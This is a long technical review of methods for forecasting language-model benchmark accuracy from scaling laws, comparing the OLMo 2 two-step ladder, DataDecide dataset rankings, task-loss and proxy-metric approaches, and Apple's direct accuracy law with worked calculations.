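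The simplest method was to train one small model on each dataset and choose the dataset whose model scored higher. With models of 150 million parameters, this method picked the right dataset in about 80% of pairs. Each small model used about 2% as much compute as a target model.

The researchers compared ranking small models with eight kinds of scaling-law forecast, most of them variations on Bhagia and colleagues' two-step method. With the same amount of compute, the best forecasts chose only as well as the ranking did.

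The forecasts were less accurate than one might expect for such a short extrapolation. The default version predicted task loss from compute and then accuracy from task loss. Even when Magnusson and colleagues fitted it to every model size below 1 billion parameters, the largest of which had used over 40% as much compute as the target, it missed by an average of 3.1 points. The OLMo 2 forecasts, which extrapolated 80 to 200 times, missed by an average of about 4 points, although on a different set of tasks and models.

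Other versions had average errors between 2.6 and 65 points. The worst was the formula with separate terms for N and D. Every model in the experiment was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so N and D always rose together and the fit could not separate their effects. The OLMo 2 ladder avoids this problem by training each model size on four different amounts of data.

Errors of about 3 points matter because good datasets often lead to similar scores. Suppose one dataset is 1 point better than another, and the forecast for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the better dataset would have the higher forecast only about 59% of the time. If both forecasts are wrong in the same way, the errors cancel and the ranking is more reliable.

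This also explains why a benchmark can be bad for forecasting scores but good for comparing datasets. The ladder's error on ARC-Easy was one of its largest, but Heineman and colleagues found that comparing 150-million-parameter models by their ARC-Easy scores identified the better dataset in 93% of pairs. The figure was only 74% for HellaSwag, which the ladder forecast well.

Heineman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks between a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio and the share of pairs of datasets that small models ranked correctly. Signal and noise were poor guides on their own. The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models trained on different datasets, divided by the average score. The noise is again the relative standard deviation over the final checkpoints. In one comparison, MMLU and CommonsenseQA had nearly the same signal, 0.054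 and 0.056, but MMLU's noise was 0.004 and CommonsenseQA's was 0.01, so MMLU's ratio was more than twice as high.

Removing noisy questions can also help. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised the share of correct choices by 2.6 percentage points. Some subjects may be noisy because their questions are flawed. Of 20 subjects known to have errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

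A scaling law may still be preferable in some cases. A fitted curve could in principle predict that the worse of two datasets at a small scale will be the better one at a larger scale, which ranking small models cannot do. *DataDecide* covers only targets with 1 billion parameters, and such reversals might matter more over a longer extrapolation. The final scores also varied on most tasks when a 1-billion-parameter run was repeated with a different random seed, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some datasets, so Magnusson and colleagues averaged three runs per dataset to decide which one was better.

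### Changes in the training recipe

The OLMo 2 forecasts cover a single training recipe and only base models before annealing. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A forecast based on pretraining loss therefore leaves out whatever the model gains in that stage.

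Changes to pretraining are a more direct threat because they can make a fitted curve obsolete. Zhao and Ren note that changing the optimisation or training data can alter the curve itself, not just a model's position on it.

Loss trends can change suddenly, as OpenAI's did. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that it has since reached losses below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted OpenAI's loss record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

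A forecaster who extended the earlier line by nine months from February 2026 would have predicted a fall in loss of 0.017, but the fall on the later line was 0.117. At a loss of around 0.8, the forecast would have been about 13% too high, compared with the ladder's average loss errors of 5.2% and 6.6%.

The comparison is not exact, because the record tracks loss over time, while the ladder's formula predicts it from N and D. If OpenAI had only trained larger models on more data, a formula fitted to its earlier models might still have been accurate. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research it had accumulated and used computing power that had become available in that time. The user presents this as the default hypothesis. If it is right, the research improvements would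 have changed the recipe, and a ladder trained on the old recipe would have predicted too high a loss.

The relationship between loss and ability also matters for safety policy. Pachocki published the record partly to support shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, AI developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. To set a limit, developers would need to know roughly what a model can do at a given loss. The ladder's step 2 errors show how uncertain that can be, even for multiple-choice tests. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

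For an ordinary forecast, the remedy is to train a new ladder whenever the recipe changes. The OLMo 2 ladder took just under 1% of the compute used to train its first two targets, so this is practical for a developer about to start a large run.

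## Why a lower task loss need not mean higher accuracy

On ARC-Challenge, most of the ladder's remaining error came from step 2, which converts task loss into accuracy. This step can give the wrong accuracy even when the loss forecast is perfect, because task loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, while a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong ones.

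### From the correct answer's probability to a score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues broke the calculation of a multiple-choice score into stages. The first is the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the negative of the task loss (before any division by length). Exponentiating this gives the answer's probability. Dividing that by the combined probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share. The model scores 1 on the question if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

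In this invented example, two models answer a question with four equally long options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Probabilities of the other two options | 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.10 and 0.05 |
| Task loss (bits) | 1.74 | 1.51 |
| Correct option's share | 43% | 39% |
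| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has a lower task loss but gets the question wrong. The four probabilities don't add up to 1 because a model also gives some probability to text other than the four options. Real answers have far smaller probabilities (a 33.6-bit HellaSwag ending has about 1 chance in 13 billion), but only the ratios between options affect the score.

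The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal share, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. Researchers sometimes use it as a smoother alternative to accuracy, but here it gets worse too, because smoothing the metric doesn't help when a wrong option has become more probable.

A model always answers correctly if it gives the correct option more than 50% of the total probability across the options. Below 50%, the correct option's share often doesn't determine whether the answer is right. A model that gives the correct option 40% is right if the other three have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 50%.

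Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of the correct and wrong options usually rose together as compute increased. A better model presumably matches the subject and style of a question more closely, which makes all the sensible options more likely. But at any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

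### The weakening link with compute

The researchers measured this effect on five model families: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. The models had 70 million to 13 billion parameters, and most families included checkpoints from partway through training. The twelve benchmarks included ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA and RACE. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models of one family. A rank correlation of 1 means more compute always gave a better score on that question.

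On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities doesn't change rank correlations, because the models stay in the same order. Dividing by the combined probability of the answer options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score then made little difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlations again.

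Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found the same ordering in at least 82.4%, 85.6% or 90.4% of combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, depending on which of three standard correlation measures they used.

Part of the final drop is an artefact of scoring each question as 0 or 1. Suppose a long list of models is ordered by compute, and those in the bottom half get a question wrong while those in the top half get it right. The rank correlation between compute and score is only about 0.87, even though the score never falls as compute rises. If only the top tenth of the models get the question right, the correlation is about 0.52. The drop from 90% to 40% is stronger evidence because the correct option's share is continuous and doesn't have this problem.

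These correlations are for single questions, but a forecaster usually wants the average over a benchmark. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't cancel out in the average. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either wrong option was close to overtaking the correct one. Gains on some questions therefore may not balance losses on others.

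Average task loss therefore cannot determine average accuracy by itself. Accuracy can still follow a smooth curve as loss changes if wrong options gain probability in a similar way from one model to the next. It followed a smooth curve for the OLMo 2 ladder on MMLU and HellaSwag.

The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but leave this to future work. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler way to include the wrong options, a loss computed over all options, but it made the ladder's forecasts worse on average.

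### One curve for six training corpora

Brandfonbrener and colleagues nevertheless provide evidence that task loss is a good guide to accuracy. They trained 88 models on each of six corpora, which ranged from educational web pages to computer code. When they plotted error rate against task loss on each benchmark, the models from all six corpora fell on roughly one curve, so models with the same task loss made about the same number of mistakes whichever corpus they were trained on.

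When the researchers instead plotted error against loss on the training corpus, each corpus had its own curve. This is partly expected, since each training loss is an average over different text. Still, the contrast supports their view that the choice of training data affects accuracy mainly by changing the task loss.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues caution that the curves for different corpora may diverge at high losses, as on HellaSwag and the science test SciQ. This matters for forecasting because the small models in a ladder have the highest losses. They also judged the agreement from plots and could not find a formula that described the curves well. A gap of 2 or 3 points between corpora would be hard to see on such a plot but large enough to spoil a forecast. That may be why the BETR paper, which compared datasets more closely, needed a separate sigmoid for each one.

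Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tried to predict error from training loss with a power law. The power law fit the average over seven tasks fairly well but was systematically wrong on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, because a power law can't level off at the guessing rate. Adding a constant for the guessing rate, with a smooth transition between the constant and the power law, improved the fits on HellaSwag and MMLU but may have introduced a bias on OpenBookQA and SciQ.

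### Scores that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

The transition from guessing to better-than-chance accuracy is the hardest part of the curve to forecast. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and compared the scores with pretraining loss.

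On eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, RACE and TriviaQA, scores improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. The threshold was about the same for all three model sizes. Du and colleagues describe such a task with a simple rule, in which performance above chance is

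f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f is a function that increases as the loss falls.

The threshold remained with smoother metrics. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability on every question.

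The answer format may explain part of the MMLU threshold, since small models score at chance when they have to pick a letter. It can't explain the threshold on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. RACE used a prompt similar to MMLU's, yet its scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues think the four tasks with a threshold are simply harder.

The value of 2.2 applies only to their corpus and tokenizer, and it may also depend on the training recipe. Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance later found that smaller models could beat larger ones on C-Eval at the same training loss (*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, 2025). On GSM8K, models trained at a constant learning rate did better than models with the same loss trained with a cosine schedule.

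Du and colleagues also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four harder tasks. A curve fitted to their scores would have been flat, even though a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on more of the same data started to improve.

Guessing the threshold is risky because a small change in loss can correspond to a large change in model size. With the amount of data fixed, Du and colleagues write the loss as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The model size at the threshold is then

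N = N₀/(η − L∞)^(1/α)

Suppose L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.35. If the true threshold is 2.1 instead of 2.2, the model needs about 1.9 times as many parameters before its score begins to rise.

### Grouping questions by difficulty

A benchmark's average loss also hides differences between its questions. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 nat on each of two questions, which means it gives each correct answer a probability of 37%. Another model with losses of 0.2 and 1.8 has the same average loss, but its probabilities are 82% and 17%, which average 49%. Two models can therefore have the same task loss but give the correct answers different average probabilities, and their accuracy also depends on the probabilities they give the wrong options.

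Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making a separate forecast for each group of similar questions. They trained nine models with 122 million to 70 billion parameters and used the eight smaller ones to forecast the largest one's performance. Each small model answered every question 100 times, which gave each question a profile of eight success rates. A clustering algorithm then grouped questions with similar profiles.

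For each group, the researchers fitted accuracy directly to training compute C:

y(C) = g + (1 − g)·exp(−a·C^−b − c)

Here g is the accuracy expected from guessing, a and b describe how accuracy rises with compute, and c lets it level off below 100%. The researchers discarded groups whose fitted curves hardly rose or looked unreliable. They forecast the target's accuracy on the remaining questions, then converted this to accuracy on the full benchmark using a smooth curve calibrated with existing models, such as Qwen2-72B.

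Across eight benchmarks, the clustering forecasts for the 70-billion-parameter model were off by an average of 1.55 percentage points and by at most 2.68. The average error was 5.29 points for a two-step forecast from pretraining loss and 3.10 for a single direct curve fitted to each whole benchmark. Xu and colleagues did not test a forecast from task loss, so the results don't show that clustering would be more accurate than the method used for OLMo 2.

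The advantage also depends on how the questions are grouped. With ordinary k-means clustering, the average error was 3.06 points, about the same as with the single direct curve. The researchers compared the clustering algorithms on the 70-billion-parameter target itself, so the 1.55-point error may be somewhat optimistic.

They then used the same groups to forecast the benchmark accuracy of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The average error over seven benchmarks was 3.11 points, compared with 3.95 for the single direct curve, but the largest error was 8.11 points.

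Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, also account for differences in difficulty, using a method from educational testing. They give each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and fit both to the probabilities that 6,612 checkpoints assigned to the correct answers on ten benchmarks. Ability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so it could replace task loss as the intermediate quantity in a forecast.

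### Giving some tokens more weight

Ordinary validation loss counts every token equally, although predicting the result of a calculation is probably a better sign of mathematical ability than predicting a comma. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) learned a separate set of token weights for each benchmark. They used 550 short texts, most from the benchmarks' own data.

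A small language model with an added scoring layer assigns a weight to each token in these texts. An evaluated model's capability score is the weighted sum of its token losses divided by the number of characters, and a sigmoid converts this score to accuracy. Ge and colleagues alternated between fitting the sigmoid and adjusting the scoring layer to bring the predicted accuracies closer to the real ones.

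They fitted the weights to the smaller models in several open families and tested them on larger models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B. The table converts their mean squared errors to root-mean-square errors in percentage points, which count large errors more heavily.

| Benchmark | Weighted token loss | Unweighted token loss | Loss on the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
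| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

The weights helped on every benchmark except HellaSwag. The choice of models may explain why loss on the correct answers gave large errors here when Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a single curve. Their models shared an architecture and a tokenizer and differed mainly in training data and scale. Ge and colleagues' models came from nine families and included chat models, whose additional training can change the probability of an answer's exact wording. Task loss therefore seems to predict accuracy much more reliably within one recipe than across developers.

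The method needs the larger model's measured losses on the 550 texts, so it replaces only step 2. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would also have to predict its capability score. The method also shows signs of overfitting, since its error on MMLU was 0.5 points for the models used in the fit and 3.8 points for the test models.

Ge and colleagues also tested the weights on two series of their own models, trained on different mixtures of data. They added early checkpoints from both series to the fit, then predicted the accuracy of later checkpoints from their losses, with errors between about 2.5 and 6.4 points.

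### Proxy metrics other than loss

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, replaced loss with other measures of how well a model predicts a good solution. They gave the model a solution written by an expert, in these experiments a stronger language model, and recorded statistics at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses and how uncertain the model was. They combined ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens, for example by rarity, to get 80 proxy metrics.

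The first test was to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. A weighted combination of the metrics, fitted on other benchmarks, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

In another test, Patel and colleagues predicted accuracy within the training run of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. For each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they chose a proxy metric using early checkpoints and fitted a curve from that metric to accuracy. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to predict the score at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into the run. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when predicting from web-text loss and 5.5 when predicting from compute.

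The proxy metrics were the most accurate of the three on five of the ten benchmarks. Their error was 0.3 points on HellaSwag, compared with 9.4 for web-text loss, but 4.9 points on ARC-Easy, compared with 0.1 for web-text loss. Patel and colleagues did not compare the proxy metrics with task loss in this test. The results also come from a single training run, so they don't show whether metrics from small models can predict a larger model's accuracy.

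The researchers also used the metrics to choose between the 25 DataDecide datasets. Their best metric ranked more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly, using models with about 0.001% of the target's compute. Since this was the best of 80 candidates, a developer who had to pick a metric in advance might do worse.

### When the model writes its own answer

A mathematical problem, like a programming problem, has many valid solutions, but a benchmark usually supplies only one. A model may solve the problem reliably and still assign a low probability to the supplied solution because it would phrase the steps differently.

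The likelihood of the supplied solution can still be informative. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used it to predict Pythia models' pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. On GSM8K, the fitted constants stayed stable even when the largest model in the fit had used about 100,000 times less compute than the target model. To get stable constants, formulas based on compute, or on N and D, needed models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute.

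This stability did not improve the forecasts much. All three approaches had similar errors for the largest model, and the likelihood formula was slightly worse when k was large. On MATH, the formula's exponent was stable over only about two orders of magnitude of compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues say it isn't obvious why the likelihood of one solution predicts success so well when many other solutions are valid. They also leave open whether this likelihood would remain a good predictor if developers optimised heavily for it.

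Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by counting correct answers instead of measuring the likelihood of a reference solution. Their predictions for the 70-billion-parameter model were off by 2.7 points on GSM8K, 0.8 on MATH and 2.4 on the programming test MBPP. However, their method requires every small model to answer every question 100 times.

The weighted token losses also cover generated answers, such as those in GSM8K, though GSM8K had the largest error of the six benchmarks. Patel and colleagues' rankings included the mathematics competition AIME and the programming competition USACO, but their accuracy forecasts covered only multiple-choice tests. They have not tested the metrics on open-ended writing, translation or tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

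## Apple's direct forecasts compared with two-step forecasts

A direct forecast needs no loss and therefore no reference answer, so it works the same way for a programming test as for a multiple-choice one. In December 2025, Jakub Krajewski and four colleagues at Apple argued for this approach in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Their direct forecasts had about a third of the error of two-step forecasts for the same models. Bhagia and colleagues had reported the opposite for OLMo 2, where direct forecasts were off by more than 30 points on average. Most of the disagreement comes from how the two teams set up their direct forecasts.

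### 130 runs and twelve benchmarks

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments at five token-to-parameter ratios, from 10 to 160. The largest model had 17.6 billion parameters and trained on 357 billion tokens. The training data was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The code and mathematics gave the models a chance of answering questions correctly on technical tests.

In six of the twelve benchmarks, the model chooses an answer: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. In the other six, it produces the answer itself: LAMBADA (predicting a missing word), the question-answering tests WebQS and TriviaQA, GSM8K, and the programming tests HumanEval and LBPP. The twelve do not include MMLU, the benchmark that mattered most for the OLMo 2 ladder.

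### Correcting for chance

To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

Q is the measured accuracy and Q_random is the score from guessing. If guessing gives 25%, a model that scores 70% has a corrected accuracy of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. On tests without answer options, Q_random is zero, so the corrected accuracy equals Q.

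For most of the multiple-choice tests, the researchers measured the guessing score instead of assuming it, by averaging the scores of ten tiny models trained on less than 10^17 FLOPs each. The averages were 29.2% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge rather than 25%, perhaps because even a barely trained model gives some kinds of wording higher probability. The choice of guessing score matters most for weak models. A score of 35% on ARC-Easy gives a corrected accuracy of 0.13 with a guessing score of 25%, but only 0.08 with the measured one.

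### The direct law and its S-shape

The law relates corrected accuracy to training compute C:

−ln Q′ = A/C^α

A and α are positive constants, fitted separately for each benchmark. Solving for accuracy gives Q′ = exp(−A/C^α). As compute grows, A/C^α shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%.

To see why this produces an S-shaped curve, suppose compute grows in equal multiples, each large enough to halve A/C^α:

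| A/C^α | Corrected accuracy | Gain from the previous row (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03% | |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 11.7 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 23.3 |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 23.9 |
| 0.25 | 77.9% | 17.2 |
| 0.125 | 88.2% | 10.4 |

Accuracy barely moves at first, then rises quickly, then levels off. A plain power law for accuracy can't fit the slow start, because it flattens from the beginning. Krajewski and colleagues saw this slow start on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, so they modelled the logarithm of accuracy.

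Differentiating with respect to ln C shows where the curve is steepest:

dQ′/d(ln C) = α·Q′·(−ln Q′)

The direct law's curve is steepest when Q′ = 1/e (36.8%), or a score of about 53% on a test with a 25% floor. A logistic curve with the same limits would be steepest halfway up, at 62.5%. The direct law therefore rises earlier and levels off more slowly. Xu and colleagues used the same curve, plus a term for the ceiling, to forecast accuracy on groups of similar questions.

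Taking logarithms a second time turns the law into a straight line:

ln(−ln Q′) = ln A − α·ln C

Ordinary least squares finds the best line exactly, without an optimiser that might stop too early. But this scale magnifies small fluctuations near chance, and a model that scores below chance has a negative Q′, which has no logarithm. The researchers therefore dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance.

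### A forecast for ARC-Easy

The paper's table appears to list e^−α and ln A under the headings "A" and "alpha". Taken literally, its values would give every model a score of 100%. When converted, the published constants for ARC-Easy are A = 4,890 and α = 0.1839.

The largest model used 3.77 × 10^22 FLOPs, so C^0.1839 is about 14,200 and A/C^α is 4,890/14,200, or 0.345. The corrected accuracy is exp(−0.345) = 0.708. Undoing the chance correction gives 0.292 + 0.708 × 0.708 = 0.793, a forecast of about 79%. The two factors of 0.708 are equal by coincidence. Ten times as much compute would lower A/C^α to 0.226 and raise the forecast to about 86%.

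These constants come from a fit to all the runs, including the one in the example, so the calculation illustrates the method but doesn't test it. When the researchers left the largest runs out of the fit, their ARC-Easy forecasts missed by an average of 1.9 points.

For models with different ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues borrow the Chinchilla formula without its irreducible term:

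−ln Q′ = A/N^α + B/D^β

With the ARC-Easy constants, the size term for the same model is 0.221 and the data term is 0.115, so the forecast is 79.8%. A model trained with the same compute but 160 tokens per parameter would have 6.3 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Its terms are 0.326 and 0.078, and its forecast is 76.5%, so overtraining to that degree would lower accuracy by about 3 points.

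To test this version, the researchers held out every run above 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and every run at 160 tokens per parameter. The average error on those runs was 1.8 points, or 6.4% relative. Direct forecasts from N and D can therefore work, at least for moderate extrapolation.

For the programming tests, they also fitted Q(C, k), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α·ln C + β·ln k + δ·ln C·ln k

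The last term lets extra attempts help more as compute grows. In this version, α is negative. Apple's researchers fitted the formula to HumanEval results with up to 32 attempts and less than 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. Its predictions for the remaining results were off by 2.8 points on average.

### Direct and two-step forecasts on the same models

For the main comparison, Krajewski and colleagues fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their two-step methods predict task loss from compute, then predict accuracy from task loss using either a straight line or a logistic curve. They also tried a "broken" scaling law, a direct formula with six constants that joins two power laws with a smooth bend.

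| Method | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error (points) | R² on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.96% | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Broken scaling law | 2.71% | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-step, logistic | 6.35% | 4.7 | 0.974 |
| Two-step, linear | 6.67% | 4.4 | 0.943 |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that a fit accounts for. A developer who had only the small runs would find the logistic version's R² of 0.974 reassuring, but its forecasts were off by nearly 5 points.

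The linear version's errors had a standard deviation of 7.0% across benchmarks, which is larger than their mean, so one or two very bad forecasts probably account for much of the average error. The logistic version's errors varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.3%, so they are stronger evidence for the direct law.

### Why the paper also reports an average error of 4.72%

Elsewhere in the paper, the same direct law has an average relative error of 4.72%. That figure covers all twelve benchmarks. The text describes the 1.96% as an average over all benchmarks too, but it matches the mean for just five of them:

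| Benchmark | Relative error of the direct law | Absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.55% | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.30% | 0.7 |
| PIQA | 1.86% | 1.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.37% | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 3.74% | 3.0 |
| WinoGrande | 1.64% | 1.2 |
| LAMBADA | 3.45% | 2.6 |
| HumanEval | 5.11% | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | 6.17% | 2.6 |
| WebQS | 7.28% | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 9.67% | 5.6 |
| LBPP | 13.43% | 1.5 |

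The first five rows have a mean relative error of 1.96%, and both this mean and their standard deviation match the published figures. The other seven rows average 6.7%, partly because the same miss is a larger relative error when scores are low. The LBPP forecasts missed by only 1.5 points, but the models solved only about 11% of the problems, so the relative error was large. The GSM8K forecasts had large errors in both percentage points and relative terms.

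The comparison with two-step forecasts seems to cover only five multiple-choice tests. The two-step average of 6.35% isn't comparable with the direct law's 4.72%, because the two averages cover different benchmarks. The paper gives no two-step averages for GSM8K or the programming tests, where a direct method would be most useful.

The broken scaling law had an average error of 4.96% over all twelve benchmarks, almost as low as the direct law's, and each law was more accurate on six. The direct law's main advantages are that it has two constants instead of six and that its forecasts changed less when the researchers moved the cutoff between small and large runs.

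Some of the remaining error comes from assuming that a perfect score is possible. Benchmarks contain mislabelled and ambiguous questions, so the researchers also tried adding a constant that lets accuracy level off below 100%. The error fell from 3.7% to 1.0% on HellaSwag and from 1.9% to 0.3% on PIQA. But the fitted ceiling on WebQS was 51%, which they consider unlikely to be right. A ceiling can't be estimated from models that score far below it. The error on LBPP halved even though its fitted ceiling stayed at 100%, so the change in fitting procedure must also have reduced the error.

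### Compounding errors

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the weakness of two-step forecasts to compounding errors, in which step 2 magnifies the errors from step 1. The constants in a direct fit are fitted to accuracy, whereas those in step 1 are fitted to the loss. In step 1, an error of a given size in the loss therefore counts the same whether it would change accuracy by 0.1 points or by 5 points.

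This is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. The researchers write that two-step versions often fitted the small runs better than direct ones did and still extrapolated worse, and they show an example from ARC-Challenge. On average, however, both two-step versions had a lower R² than both direct formulas, so part of the gap may come from curves that fitted less well. Putting the large models' measured losses into step 2, as Bhagia and colleagues did for OLMo 2, could separate the causes, but the Apple paper reports no such test.

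The Apple team may also have chosen a weak intermediate loss. They found that almost any loss, whether on the correct answers or on various web texts, tracked accuracy closely, and concluded that the choice makes little difference. But all these losses fall together when models share one training mix, so a close fit can't show which one extrapolates best. For the OLMo 2 models, for instance, loss on C4 web text gave far better ARC-Challenge forecasts than task loss did.

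Another concern is how much compute the fitting runs need. The paper lists about 40 runs at 20 tokens per parameter within the fitting range, which together used about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, nearly 90% as much as the largest target. The OLMo 2 ladder used 1.3% of its largest target's compute. The researchers also tried lower cutoffs and counted a forecast as successful if its relative error was below 10%. The direct law needed less compute than the two-step versions to succeed reliably, but they warn that every benchmark has a threshold below which the fits become fragile.

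### The one-step test on OLMo 2

Bhagia and colleagues built their one-step forecast by putting the Chinchilla formula inside the ladder's sigmoid:

Acc(N, D) = a/(1 + exp(−(A/N^α + B/D^β + E))) + b

This fit had to estimate seven constants from only the final scores of the 16 ladder models. Unlike the two-step version, it could not use intermediate checkpoints or the artificial point at zero loss.

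Most of the average error of more than 30 points comes from four of the eight tasks. On the other four, the one-step forecasts were no worse than the two-step forecasts, whose errors on those tasks add up to only about 15 points for the 7B model. The one-step forecasts must therefore have missed by more than 55 points on average on the four worst tasks. The target model scored 49% on MMLU and between 60% and 74% on the other three of these tasks, so errors that large mean that the fits failed completely. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted function did not change with model size.

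Such a failure reveals little about Apple's law, which has a different formula and had a much easier test:

| | Apple's direct law | One-step test on OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constants to fit | 2 | 7 |
| Score from guessing | Set before the fit | Fitted |
| Highest possible score | Fixed at 100% | Fitted |
| Finished runs available for the fit | About 40 | 16 |
| Tokens per parameter in the fit | 20 | 20 to 200 |
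| Tokens per parameter in the targets | 20 | About 570 (7B) and 380 (13B) |
| Largest increase in compute | 6.7 times | 80 times (7B) and 200 times (13B) |

How a method handles chance-level accuracy probably matters a great deal. If most of the small models score near the bottom of the curve, a fit with a free floor and a free ceiling can offset an error in one with an error in the other. Apple's method leaves neither free. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the floor in advance, at 25% for four-option tests and zero for open-ended ones. It forecasts scores directly from features such as model size and training tokens, using a logistic curve and an adjustment for each model family.

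Extrapolating further also increases the error, but it can't explain errors of 30 points. In Apple's law, an error in α shifts ln(−ln Q′) in proportion to the logarithm of the increase in compute. That logarithm is 1.9 for a 6.7-fold increase and 5.3 for a 200-fold increase, so the same error in α shifts the forecast about 2.8 times as far. An error of 1.5 points might grow to about 4 points, close to the ladder's average two-step error of 4.2 points for the 13B model.

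Forecasting is even harder when the ratio of tokens to parameters varies, because the fit has to separate the effects of model size and data. Apple's version with parameters (N) and tokens (D) handled this with four constants, but Apple fitted it on ratios up to 80 and tested it only up to 160.

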